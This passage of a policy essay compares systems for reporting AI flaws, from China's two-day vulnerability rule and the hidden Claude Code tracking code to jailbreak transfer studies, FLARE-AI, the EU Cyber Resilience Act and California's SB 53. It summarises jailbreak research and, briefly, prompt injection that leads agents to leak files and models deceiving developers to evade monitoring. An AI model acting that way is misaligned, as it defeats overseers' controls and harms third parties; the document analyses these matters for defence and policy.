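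The program then hid the results in the instructions it sent to the model with each request. If the time zone was Chinese, it wrote the date as 2026/06/30 instead of 2026-06-30. It also replaced the apostrophe in "Today's date is" with one of three almost identical characters, depending on whether the address was Chinese, linked to a Chinese AI laboratory, or both.

Two date formats and four apostrophes, counting the ordinary one, give eight combinations. Anthropic could therefore use the hidden mark to infer that a user was probably in China and connected through a Chinese laboratory's server, but the mark could not encode a name or a street address. The NVDB's description is broadly right, though it makes the mechanism sound more intrusive than it was. Users still had good reason to object, because Anthropic had disguised the code and never mentioned it in the release notes.

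Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, responded a week before the NVDB's warning. He said the code was an experiment, begun in March, to detect people who resold access to Claude without permission and to prevent distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). He added that Anthropic had since introduced stronger protections and was removing the code. 屠 notes that the company did not dispute Thereallo's technical findings or explain why it had kept the mechanism secret.

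Anthropic replied to the NVDB's warning that people in China were not supposed to be using Claude Code, according to *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026). The company blocks access from China, but people there can get around the block with a VPN or an intermediary service (CBS News, *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*).

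The warning also came during a commercial dispute. Anthropic had accused Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack on its models, according to *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking* (Stan, 2026). Alibaba had then banned its employees from using Claude Code from 10 July, citing the hidden code. The dispute may have made MIIT keener to publish the warning, but the facts behind the warning did not depend on it.

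The warning came too late to give users much protection. Developers had been discussing the code for about a week, and Anthropic had planned to remove it in a release on 1 or 2 July. The NVDB listed the same first and last versions as the public account of Thereallo's findings, so its "monitoring" may have mostly meant following the news. The warning could still help people who had not heard about the code or had not updated the program.

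TechNews' *稱 Claude Code 藏後門，工信部公告建議中國使用者解除安裝* (2026) attributes the notice to the NVDB's database for general network products, although CAIVD had been open for almost seven months by then. That database was a reasonable choice, since the hidden code was in the program around the model and not in the model itself. The choice also suggests that MIIT treats an AI agent that people install on their computers as an ordinary network product. It is much weaker evidence of how MIIT would treat a jailbreak of a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers.

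If the hidden code counts as a vulnerability, a researcher in China could not lawfully have published Thereallo's findings when Thereallo did. Article 9 would have required the researcher to wait for Anthropic's fix or ask to publish early. Because Anthropic had added the code deliberately, this would have let the company decide when its users found out. The rule works better when a company wants to fix a mistake than when it wants to keep a feature hidden.

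#### Reports remain secret

Public warnings reveal little about what companies and researchers have reported privately. Details of the Claude Code mechanism, for example, were online before the NVDB mentioned it. Since the private reports stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether any company has ever reported a jailbreak to MIIT, or what the ministry did with any such report.

### Harmful answers and the internet regulator

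The CAC, rather than MIIT, leads on harmful content from chatbots. In 2023, it and six other government bodies, including MIIT, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which apply to services that generate text, images and other content for the public in China. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the problem by means such as further training the model, and report to the relevant authorities. It sets no fixed deadline for the report.

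If someone finds a phrase that makes a Chinese chatbot produce banned political material, the CAC is mainly concerned with the material. MIIT, if it regards the jailbreak as a vulnerability, is concerned with the weakness that let the user get past the chatbot's restrictions. The provider may then have to deal with both authorities over the same phrase. By contrast, a prompt injection that makes an agent send private files to a stranger is mainly a security matter, because the agent may not have produced any illegal content.

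The two kinds of report can also contain different information. Under Article 14 of the Measures, the provider could describe the illegal material and explain how it had corrected the problem. The NVDB's form, as Cary described it, calls for exact instructions for triggering the flaw. For a jailbreak, that could mean including the working phrase, which anyone with access to the report could try on the chatbot until the provider fixed the flaw.

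A provider can also remove the immediate content problem without fixing the underlying security flaw. If it blocks only the exact phrase used in a jailbreak, for instance, a slightly different one might work the next day. The division of work between the two authorities is not necessarily a problem, since good repairs would serve both. But it gives a provider some room to choose how to describe a jailbreak, and the provider may prefer the description that leads to less paperwork.

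### Duties and voluntary commitments

The latest step came on 10 November 2026, when the NVDB and an initial group of 18 commercial platforms that collect flaw reports signed a self-discipline pact, according to 第一财经's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026). The platforms include Butian and Vulbox. The NVDB organised the drafting of the pact, whose 18 articles cover matters such as registration, user management, and how platforms assess, handle and publish flaws.

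The announcement of the pact does not mention AI. The platforms' commitments concern network products, so whether they cover a chatbot or an open-weight model depends on how "network product" is defined. The scope of the two-day duty depends on the same unsettled definition. If a platform applies the commitments to AI products, it will have agreed on procedures for handling jailbreak reports, even if the law does not require anyone to file them.

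The announcements about CAIVD, AIVD, the alliance and the pact do not create a new duty to report AI flaws. A provider's legal duties still come from the 2021 regulations, the Cybersecurity Law and, where a service produces illegal content, the CAC's Measures.

An AI company may still find a voluntary database hard to ignore. CAICT is responsible for urging providers to fix their products, and it belongs to the ministry that penalised Alibaba Cloud over Log4Shell.

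## What two-day government reporting would change for jailbreaks

Suppose a government settled the legal doubts and required AI companies to report every jailbreak within two days. The argument for copying China's rule in this way has five premises:

1. A flaw is a distinct defect.
2. Its maker can fix it.
3. Secrecy until then protects users.
4. The number of reports is manageable.
5. The agency that receives the reports uses them for defence.

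Most AI flaws with CVE numbers fit these premises about as well as other software flaws do, but jailbreaks fit them less well. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro, counted 2,130 AI flaws with CVE numbers in 2025, or about 41 a week. Just over half of such flaws published since 2018 concern graphics chips and other AI hardware, and most of the rest are in the software around models.

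### What to count as one flaw

The photo viewer's missing check is one flaw, however many files can exploit it. Jailbreaks are much harder to count. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 inputs. A company required to report these could count 10,329 flaws or 33. It could even count one, because Angell and colleagues suspect that jailbreaks succeed partly through a deeper fault in how models represent text internally.

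A jailbreak may not be specific to a single product either. Angell and colleagues ran their inputs on 20 open-weight models from three families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They also measured how similar the models were by comparing which harmless prompts each model represented in similar ways. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted fairly well whether it would work on the other. For less similar pairs, the accuracy of this prediction varied.

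A regulator could deal with this by asking for one report per family of jailbreaks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) calls such a family a patch region and defines it as the attacks that a single repair can address. The paper's example shows how much the choice of unit matters. Testers find attacks at random from a set of N. When k attacks are still unrepaired, the chance that the next find is one of them is k/N, so the expected wait is N/k finds. If each repair stops only one attack, repairing all N takes an expected N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) finds.

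Testers would need about 7,500 finds, counting repeats, to discover all 1,000 attacks. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, they would need only about 29.

Nobody knows which jailbreaks belong to a family until someone has tried a repair, which may take much longer than two days. *PatchBench* (2026), a set of jailbreak failures for testing repairs, avoids this problem by counting each prompt, together with its harmful answer, as one failure. This gives researchers something definite to repair, but an agency that counted the same way would receive a vast number of tiny reports. A workable rule would have to let companies group jailbreaks provisionally and correct the grouping later.

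### How long a fix lasts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has found universal jailbreaks in every AI system it has tested. These are techniques that override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. No developer in those tests had fixed the problem, if a fix means that no jailbreak works any more.

But developers can make jailbreaks much harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one as in the other. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at the institute, said the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. Davies also found that a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it resisted jailbreaks. The improvement came from developers'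 work on safeguards, so a rule that pushed them to do more of that work could help.

The differences between companies support the same conclusion. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI ran the same tests on four leading models, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. A model that passed might still fail against someone with more time or money. But FAR.AI built its proposed minimum standard entirely from defences that some developers already use, so companies with weaker safeguards could adopt them.

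Software patches are often incomplete too. *P2Patch* (2026) tested repairs that already blocked the exploit used to build them. In 41 of 101 runs, an automated attacker found another way to exploit the same vulnerability. In four runs, it was still finding new ways in the fourth and final round. These repairs may be worse than the ones software makers release, but the results show that blocking one exploit is weak evidence that a flaw is fixed, in software as well as in models.

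The photo viewer's maker can eventually write the correct check, but an AI developer cannot list every sentence that its model should resist. Fixing a jailbreak can also change how the model responds to similar but harmless requests, so the developer needs time to test for this.

Some companies don't fix even publicly known jailbreaks. In May 2026 FAR.AI reported that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill got past the model's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts, depending on the type of harm. This is a good reason to give an agency a record of known jailbreaks. With that record, officials could have asked DeepSeek before the release whether it had tested the old jailbreak on the new model. They would have needed to follow up on the jailbreak, but not to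 hear about it within two days.

### Whether secrecy protects people

A flaw in the photo viewer endangers the people who use it, and they can protect themselves by installing the patch. With a jailbreak, the user is often the attacker, and the victims are other people who have no patch to install. Secrecy protects them only if would-be attackers can't easily find a jailbreak themselves.

By Davies's figures, finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Keeping a jailbreak secret achieves little if an attacker can find another in ten minutes, but it is more useful when the search takes an expert several hours. These times come from specialists, so secrecy probably stops more amateurs than the figures suggest.

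A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can protect all its users at once by changing the model or adding a filter. Users of the photo viewer may ignore an update for months, so in this respect the third premise fits a hosted chatbot better.

Two-day reporting suits open-weight models least, because developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone who wants harmful answers has a good reason to keep the old version. Davies found that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

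*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, answered 0.3% of direct harmful requests in tests. With the bypass, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%. A rule that kept the bypass secret until every downloaded copy was safe would keep it secret indefinitely.

Many businesses run open-weight models inside their own products and can put a filter in front of the model if someone tells them about a jailbreak. An early private warning therefore helps them more than secrecy does. The 2021 regulations partly allow for this by requiring a provider to warn manufacturers that build on its product when those manufacturers need to act.

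### Too many reports

In June 2026 Apple limited how many new security reports a researcher can submit and added a 30-day cooling-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Researchers can ask for a higher quota. Apple blamed a flood of AI-written reports, many of which described flaws that did not exist.

The cap also delayed a serious report. Bynario, a seven-person start-up in Milan, said it had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in macOS in three weeks. Apple accepted five of the company's reports in 2026 and then refused more, according to IT之家's *因AI生成大量低质漏洞报告，苹果限制安全研究人员漏洞提交数量* (2026). The flaws Bynario could not report included a way to take full control of a Mac. Apple has since contacted the company and is reviewing its findings. Apple uses AI to help sort reports, but a person still has to confirm each one.

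Other organisations have had similar trouble. Reports to Bugcrowd, which runs reward schemes for companies including OpenAI, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false, according to *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop*. The makers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, suspended their rewards in January. curl's maintainer had considered this in *Death by a thousand slops*, but expected it to put off some skilled researchers. He also doubted that it would stop the worthless reports, because many people who send them believe they are helping.

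A rule like China's would avoid some of this because it places the duty on companies, which must verify flaws and can discard imaginary ones. But a company that risks a fine for leaving something out has a reason to report doubtful cases too. Testers with AI tools can also find a great many real flaws, as Bynario did.

A computer can do much of the work of checking jailbreak reports, which is an advantage over most bug reports. Angell and colleagues gave 10,329 inputs to 20 models, collected ten answers to each input from every model, and had another model score how helpful and harmful the answers were, about two million in all. An agency could process reports in a similar way. It would still need experts to judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, so its workload would depend more on the number of serious reports than on the total.

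### A central body that sees every model

The best reason for central reporting is that an agency that receives reports from every company could notice a weakness their products share and warn them all. This reason applies much more to AI than to most software. A company that finds a jailbreak in its own model has little reason to tell its competitors, even if the same input works on their models. CERT/CC gave this kind of warning on a small scale in 2025, about jailbreaks that worked on several chatbots.

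CAICT, the institute that runs MIIT's database for AI products, already has some experience comparing models. In July 2025 it released an assessment of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT rated nine models medium risk and two high risk. It anonymises most of the results it publishes, so companies that build on these models can learn little from the results, but CAICT's own staff can see which weaknesses recur.

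A country that copied the 2021 regulations would have to add a duty to warn other AI makers whose models share a reported weakness. The regulations require a provider to notify the supplier of a flawed component and the customers who need to act, but the makers of two competing models are neither supplier nor customer to each other. MIIT must pass reports to CNCERT/CC and the police, but not to other makers.

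The same reports would also give the agency working jailbreaks for many companies' models. It could use them to make the models do work their developers trained them to refuse, such as planning a cyberattack. In China, the MSS can probably see the software flaws reported under the two-day rule, though the evidence that hackers use these reports is mostly circumstantial.

Companies that report jailbreaks to their government could also unintentionally give it jailbreaks that work on models made in other countries. A guest on CyberScoop's podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on leading systems.

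Distillation can make jailbreaks more likely to transfer between models. Angell and colleagues trained models to imitate other models' answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks developed on the imitator then worked better on the original. The experiments used fairly small models, so the effect may differ for the largest ones. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of distilling its models. If a Chinese model had learned from an American one in this way, a jailbreak that the Chinese developer reported to MIIT would be more likely to work on the American model too.

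A capable intelligence service can find many jailbreaks without reports, since the UK institute found them in every system it tested. The reports would save it only minutes on weakly protected models. They would help most with the best-protected models, where finding a new jailbreak can take experts many hours.

An agency could reduce the danger by asking companies to describe a jailbreak without including the working input, but other makers would then find it harder to test their own models. If the agency did send them the input, each company would have a jailbreak that worked on its competitors' models until the slowest of them fixed the flaw. No design removes this conflict entirely, and how much detail to share depends on how much companies trust the agency.

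### A jailbreak found on a Monday

A hypothetical Chinese company has a family of three models. One runs the company's chatbot, another is small enough for laptop makers to install on their machines, and the third has open weights that anyone can download. The company's testers find an input that defeats the safeguards of all three. In this example, MIIT is assumed to treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities and all three models as network products.

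The chatbot is the most doubtful case of the three because the company supplies it as a service. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, says the two-day duty applies to network operators, which would include a company that runs a chatbot. Article 7 names only providers, so the guide is probably mistaken, but a cautious company might follow it.

| Time | What happens | What the rules require |
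|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 September, 10:00 | A tester gets the laptop model to help with a cyberattack. | The company must verify the flaw immediately. Its two days probably begin now. |
| Monday, 16:00 | Repeated tests show that the input works on all three models, but less often on the chatbot. | The company must assess how serious and widespread the flaw is. |
| Tuesday 8 September | Engineers add a filter to the chatbot and warn the laptop makers. | Each laptop maker now has two days to file its own report. |
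| Wednesday 9 September, by 20:00 | The company reports to the NVDB. | This is the deadline if the platform still closes at 8 p.m., as it did in 2023. |
| Friday 18 September | The company releases retrained versions of the laptop and open-weight models. | It must tell users how to install them and help them do so. |
| From 18 September | The company or anyone else may publish an account of the jailbreak that points to the new versions. | Attack tools remain banned, and major state events can delay publication. |

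The company might argue that its two days began at 16:00 on Monday, when it knew that the first success was not a fluke. Models can answer the same input differently, which is why Angell and colleagues collected ten answers to each input. But the wording of the regulations gives this argument little support, so 10:00 is the safer starting point. If the tester had found the input on a Friday, the report would have been due on Sunday.

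By Wednesday the company can name the affected models and versions, say which kinds of harmful request succeed, and give the success rate on each model. If the NVDB's form is unchanged, the company will also have to supply the input or explain how to reproduce the jailbreak. It probably can't yet say why the input works, how many rewordings would also work, or whether other companies' models have the same weakness. The photo viewer's maker, by contrast, could have found the missing check in that time.

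The regulations don't define what counts as fixing a model. Tuesday's filter may be enough for the chatbot if it stops the input and obvious rewordings, but it doesn't protect the model on the laptops or the downloaded weights. Publishing the chatbot's flaw on Tuesday would reveal how to attack those two models, so a careful researcher would wait until the company had offered a repair for the whole family.

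Publication becomes lawful on 18 September because the company has offered a repair by then, whether or not people have installed it. Some people will still run the old model because they haven't updated it or prefer the old weights. If the retraining had failed, the ban would have continued unless MIIT and the police approved early publication.

### Hundreds of variants a week

Now suppose the testers use an automated tool that finds 300 working variants a week. If each variant counts as a separate flaw, the company would have to meet 300 two-day deadlines every week, including any that fall on weekends. In a year it would file 15,600 reports, more than seven times the number of AI-related CVEs in 2025.

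The CNVD's weekly bulletin *信息安全漏洞周报* (2024) lists 420 flaws of all kinds recorded in one week of November 2024, and the following issue lists 325 for the next week. One AI company could therefore report nearly as many flaws as the whole database recorded. The CNVD has experience with larger numbers, since it received 19,639 reports of flaws affecting government bodies, companies and other institutions in the first of those weeks and 3,062 in the second. But it would learn little from 300 versions of the same jailbreak.

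If all the variants count as one flaw, the company can file a single report on 9 September and add to it as its testers learn more. This is far more practical, but makes it unclear when the flaw is fixed. The versions released on 18 September might stop every variant from the first week, and the tool might then find 300 more by the 25th. If the flaw still counts as unfixed at that point, researchers have to stay silent for as long as the tool keeps finding variants that work. If each week's variants count as a new flaw, researchers are allowed to publish the old ones, which could help attackers guess the new ones.

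Requiring a report for each variant would also discourage testing. The company could cut its paperwork by running the tool less often, and MIIT might mistake the drop in reports for an improvement in safety. Letting companies report routine test results in batches would remove most of this incentive.

### Reporting everything or only serious flaws

The 2021 regulations have no severity threshold, so a two-day rule copied from them would treat a jailbreak that produces rude jokes the same as one that helps someone make biological weapons. A threshold would spare companies and reviewers most of the work of handling these reports. However, the usual severity measures, including those in the Chinese standard, are based on damage to the attacked system, while a jailbreak mainly endangers third parties.

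The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, has proposed a scale designed for jailbreaks, which grades them by the capability an attacker gains, their scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The bypass for Kimi K3.1 Pro would presumably rate highly on scope and ease, because the same short text worked for every type of threat FAR.AI tested. Its capability rating would depend on how much the model's answers helped an attacker.

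That last judgement is the hardest to make in two days, since deciding whether an answer is useful may take specialists in biology or cybersecurity. Even ordinary flaws often go unrated. Girnus and colleagues found severity scores for only 3,257 of the 6,086 AI-related flaws published from 2018 to 2025. A deadline that began once the company had rated the jailbreak would allow time for proper tests, but the company could delay the rating. A safer rule would require a provisional rating within two days and a final one later.

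A company that rates the severity of jailbreaks of its own models has a reason to rate them low, just as it has a reason to say that a jailbreak isn't a vulnerability. An agency could check a random sample of the low ratings, which would take much less work than reading every report.

A severity threshold could also hide the shared weaknesses that make central reporting attractive. CERT/CC considered each of the 2025 jailbreaks minor on its own but more serious because they affected so many services. If every company had applied a threshold to its own model, perhaps none would have reported them. An agency that received only severe cases would hold fewer jailbreaks, but those would be the most valuable to steal.

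A rule could instead require companies to report severe jailbreaks within two days, at first without the working input, and to send monthly counts of the rest, grouped by method and model. The counts would show when a method worked on several companies' models, but would be of little use to anyone who stole them. The agency could ask for an input when it needed one to warn other makers. This would be slower than collecting everything at the start, and the delay could matter in an emergency.

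## Other systems for reporting AI flaws

Outside China, the person who finds a jailbreak usually decides whether to report it and to whom. Most reports go to a single company, under that company's own rules. Researchers have built FLARE-AI, a shared form for sending one report to many recipients. Some governments have also introduced legal duties to report. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, requires manufacturers to report certain flaws. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents.

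| | China's 2021 regulations | Cyber Resilience Act | SB 53 | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers must | Manufacturers must, and so must some open-source organisations | Developers of frontier models must | Anyone may |
| Trigger | Any security flaw in the provider's product | A flaw that a malicious actor has exploited, or a severe security incident | A critical safety incident | Any flaw or incident |
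| Deadline | Two days | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
| First recipient | MIIT's NVDB | A national response team and normally ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | California's Office of Emergency Services | Whomever the reporter chooses |
| Who else sees it | CNCERT/CC and the police, and probably the MSS | Response teams wherever the product is sold, and market regulators in part | Other state bodies and the federal government, if the office passes it on | Anyone the recipients tell |
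| When the public may know | After a fix, or earlier if MIIT and the police agree | In a public database after a fix, though affected users must hear sooner | In anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | When the reporter or a recipient publishes it |

### Companies' own policies

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. They presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They drew the vendors from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, then looked for each vendor's disclosure policy on its website, on reward platforms and through search engines.

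The study found no reporting channel at 96 of the vendors (36%), not even an email address for security reports. About 40% of the vendors paid for reports, and 16% accepted them without paying. Forty-eight vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that develop models, about half mentioned AI flaws and 8% had no reporting channel.

Of the eleven vendors that took a position on jailbreaks, eight refused reports of them. Vendors were more willing to accept reports of prompt injections, which ten policies allowed and four excluded. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data allowed reports of it. Companies thus tend to accept reports of an AI flaw when it breaks an ordinary security guarantee. DeepSeek reasoned the same way when it told CERT/CC that a jailbreak was not an architectural vulnerability.

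Google said that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that the problem might be impossible to fix fully. But a jailbreak can also endanger people outside the session, and a company still needs reports of jailbreaks to make them harder to find, even if it cannot eliminate them.

A company that excludes jailbreaks from its rewards may still want to hear about them. Eight vendors, including OpenAI, directed reports of AI problems to a separate form or address and did not pay for them. Another 115 vendors had policies or hosted programmes that did not address AI flaws, though some may accept reports of them under their general terms. The maker of the programming tool Cursor, for example, fixed a prompt injection although its policy did not mention AI.

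The policies date from August 2025 or earlier. More than fifteen vendors updated their rules on AI flaws in the first eight months of that year, so some companies that refused jailbreak reports then may accept them now.

The study also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving these vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. News reports probably exaggerate this gap, since journalists notice an offensive chatbot more easily than a data leak. Even so, the gap suggests that there is no obvious way to report many of the failures people complain about.

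### How FLARE-AI works

A report to one AI developer rarely reaches the others. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. The forms also differ widely. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while one run by the American organisation MITRE has 53. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a researcher might need a day or more to inform a dozen organisations.

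FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is meant to replace this work with one form. Its developers built it with CERT/CC, MITRE, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and several AI companies, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

Suppose a researcher finds a phrase that makes four companies' chatbots explain how to write malicious software. The form's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The researcher answers no, yes and no, so the form then shows the questions for a vulnerability that nobody has yet exploited.

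The researcher then names the affected models and describes the flaw. Only six fields are required, but a detailed report can fill up to 30, including the steps for reproducing the jailbreak and the researcher's plans for publishing it. Recipients need to know these plans to decide how urgently to act. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only CERT/CC's and Google's included a question about them.

Finally, FLARE-AI produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The researcher can download the report and send it, or let FLARE-AI distribute it. The program suggests recipients based on the researcher's answers, in this case the four developers and probably CERT/CC, and the researcher chooses among them. FLARE-AI is designed to send developers the full technical details but to send public AI incident databases only the information fit to publish.

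FLARE-AI does not publish reports itself. A report sent to CERT/CC enters VINCE, the platform the centre uses to coordinate repairs to ordinary software. Specialists there review it and, if they think it necessary, contact the affected companies. They can also assign a CVE number and publish a warning, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC did much of this by hand for the two jailbreaks it publicised in 2025.

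#### What FLARE-AI cannot do yet

FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when its developers released it on 1 July 2026. Longpre and colleagues describe it as letting reporters choose among dozens of recipients, but Zhu and colleagues wrote at the launch that reports were reaching only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, which helped the developers correct confusing questions. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

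FLARE-AI does not collect reports centrally, so it does not create a store of unrepaired flaws like the NVDB. But if the researcher sends the phrase to all four developers, each will have a copy, and a leak at any one of them endangers the others.

The lack of a central collection also means nobody automatically sees every report. CERT/CC can notice that several models share a weakness only if reporters choose to send it their reports. Chinese providers must report to MIIT, but MIIT has no duty to warn the makers of similar models. FLARE-AI makes such warnings easy to send but cannot compel anyone to send them or developers to fix anything.

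### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is the closest legal parallel to the 2021 regulations because it also requires companies to tell governments about flaws that may have no fix. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. That duty covers products already on the market, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The EU's reporting platform was running by 14 September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026).

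The main difference from the Chinese rule is that a manufacturer has to report a flaw only if someone has exploited it. Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* reproduces the legal definition, which requires "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the permission of the system's owner. ENISA's factsheet *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses a narrower description, referring to flaws that attackers are "currently" exploiting. The legal definition also fits flaws exploited in attacks that have ended, so a careful manufacturer would report those too.

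Once the manufacturer learns of the exploitation, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the same first two deadlines for incident reports but allows a month for the final report.

In the earlier example, the photo viewer's maker heard from a researcher on 3 June 2026 and released an update on 20 July. If the EU's reporting duty had already applied, the researcher's email alone would not have required a report. But if the maker had discovered at noon on 15 June that criminals were using the flaw, it would have had until noon on 16 June for the warning, noon on 18 June for the notification and 3 August for the final report. The EU's deadline is shorter than China's, but it does not apply to most flaws.

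The manufacturer files its report with the response team in the country where it has its main base, and ENISA normally receives the report at the same time. The response team then passes it to its counterparts in every member state where the product is available, which can be all 27. After the flaw is fixed, ENISA adds it to a public database with the manufacturer's agreement. The Act does not forbid researchers to publish their findings or discuss them with people abroad.

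#### How the Act would apply to a jailbreak

The Act defines a product as software or hardware together with its "remote data processing solutions". This appears to cover a model on a company's servers if the company's app depends on it, a case that the Chinese regulations leave unclear. It is less clear whether the Act covers a chatbot that people use only through a web page. Under both the Act and the Chinese regulations, it is debatable whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability.

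Even if it is one, the definition's reference to the system's owner would exclude many jailbreaks of open-weight models. A criminal who jailbreaks a downloaded model on a home computer owns the system and needs nobody's permission, so the developer would have nothing to report, even though these jailbreaks are the hardest to fix. Someone who jailbreaks a hosted chatbot is using the company's system against its rules, which fits the definition better.

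The trigger would also filter out a smaller share of jailbreaks than of software flaws. As far as anyone knows, attackers never exploit most software flaws, but people may start using a jailbreak within hours of its being posted on social media. If every user who wanted forbidden answers counted as a malicious actor, a developer could have to issue a new warning almost every day. A regulator would have to decide which uses are serious enough to require a warning.

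### The objection to the Act and its safeguards

In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law, 56 security experts from organisations including Google and Trend Micro objected in an open letter, according to EFF, an American digital rights group. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) warns that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a running list of software with unrepaired flaws. Governments could use the list for surveillance, and hackers could steal it. The signatories added that a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct a flaw just from knowing it exists.

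They also expected companies and researchers to cooperate less, because a company might not welcome a report that triggered a series of government notifications. They asked the EU to remove the duty or change it so that agencies could not use the reports for intelligence or attacks, companies would report only after releasing a fix, and flaws that researchers had exploited in good faith would be exempt.

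The EU adopted the Act a year later and met these requests only in part. The definition refers to a malicious actor, which excludes good-faith research. But companies still have to report before a fix exists, and Articles 16 and 17, which set out how authorities handle the reports, do not forbid offensive use. China's Cybersecurity Law contains such a limit, but Chinese hackers are suspected of benefiting anyway. This suggests that a written ban would reassure few people unless outsiders could check that agencies obeyed it.

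Articles 16 and 17 contain other safeguards. Authorities may share information about unrepaired flaws only with those who need it, and reporting a flaw does not by itself increase a company's legal liability. In exceptional cases, the response team that first receives a report may delay passing it to other countries.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets the conditions for such a delay. The risks of sharing must outweigh the benefits, and ordinary restrictions on handling the report must be insufficient. One of several other conditions must also be met, such as that the manufacturer expects a fix within 72 hours or that the report contains enough information to build an exploit. The photo viewer's maker needed weeks, so the 72-hour condition would not be met. But an attacker who read "the program does not check the length of the title" would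 have almost everything needed to build an exploit, so the response team might withhold the report from other countries until the update was ready.

The team can also withhold reports from a counterpart if hackers have broken into it, or if the team has good reason to think the counterpart cannot keep them secret. ENISA's access is harder to restrict. It receives the details of the 72-hour notification except in a few cases, such as when sharing them would create an imminent and serious risk.

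These delays reduce the number of governments that learn about a flaw, but the first response team always receives the report, so they don't help a manufacturer that distrusts its own government. The narrow reporting requirement protects users more, because at least one attacker already knows about any flaw that a company has to report. A spy agency gains less from learning about such a flaw than about a secret one, and defenders urgently need to know about it.

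### Incidents and flaws

Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation. A flaw is a condition that could allow a violation, whether or not one has occurred. If a tester gets a chatbot to explain how to make a pathogen, they have found a flaw. An incident occurs if someone follows the explanation and people fall ill.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, mainly concerns incidents. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers deaths and injuries caused by stolen model weights or by a developer losing control of its model, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. It does not require a developer to report an ordinary jailbreak that its testers found.

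Unlike other incidents under SB 53, deception by a model can be reportable before anyone is hurt. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. China's 2021 regulations probably do not cover this kind of failure.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report serious incidents to a national authority within 15 days. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, under a separate rule.

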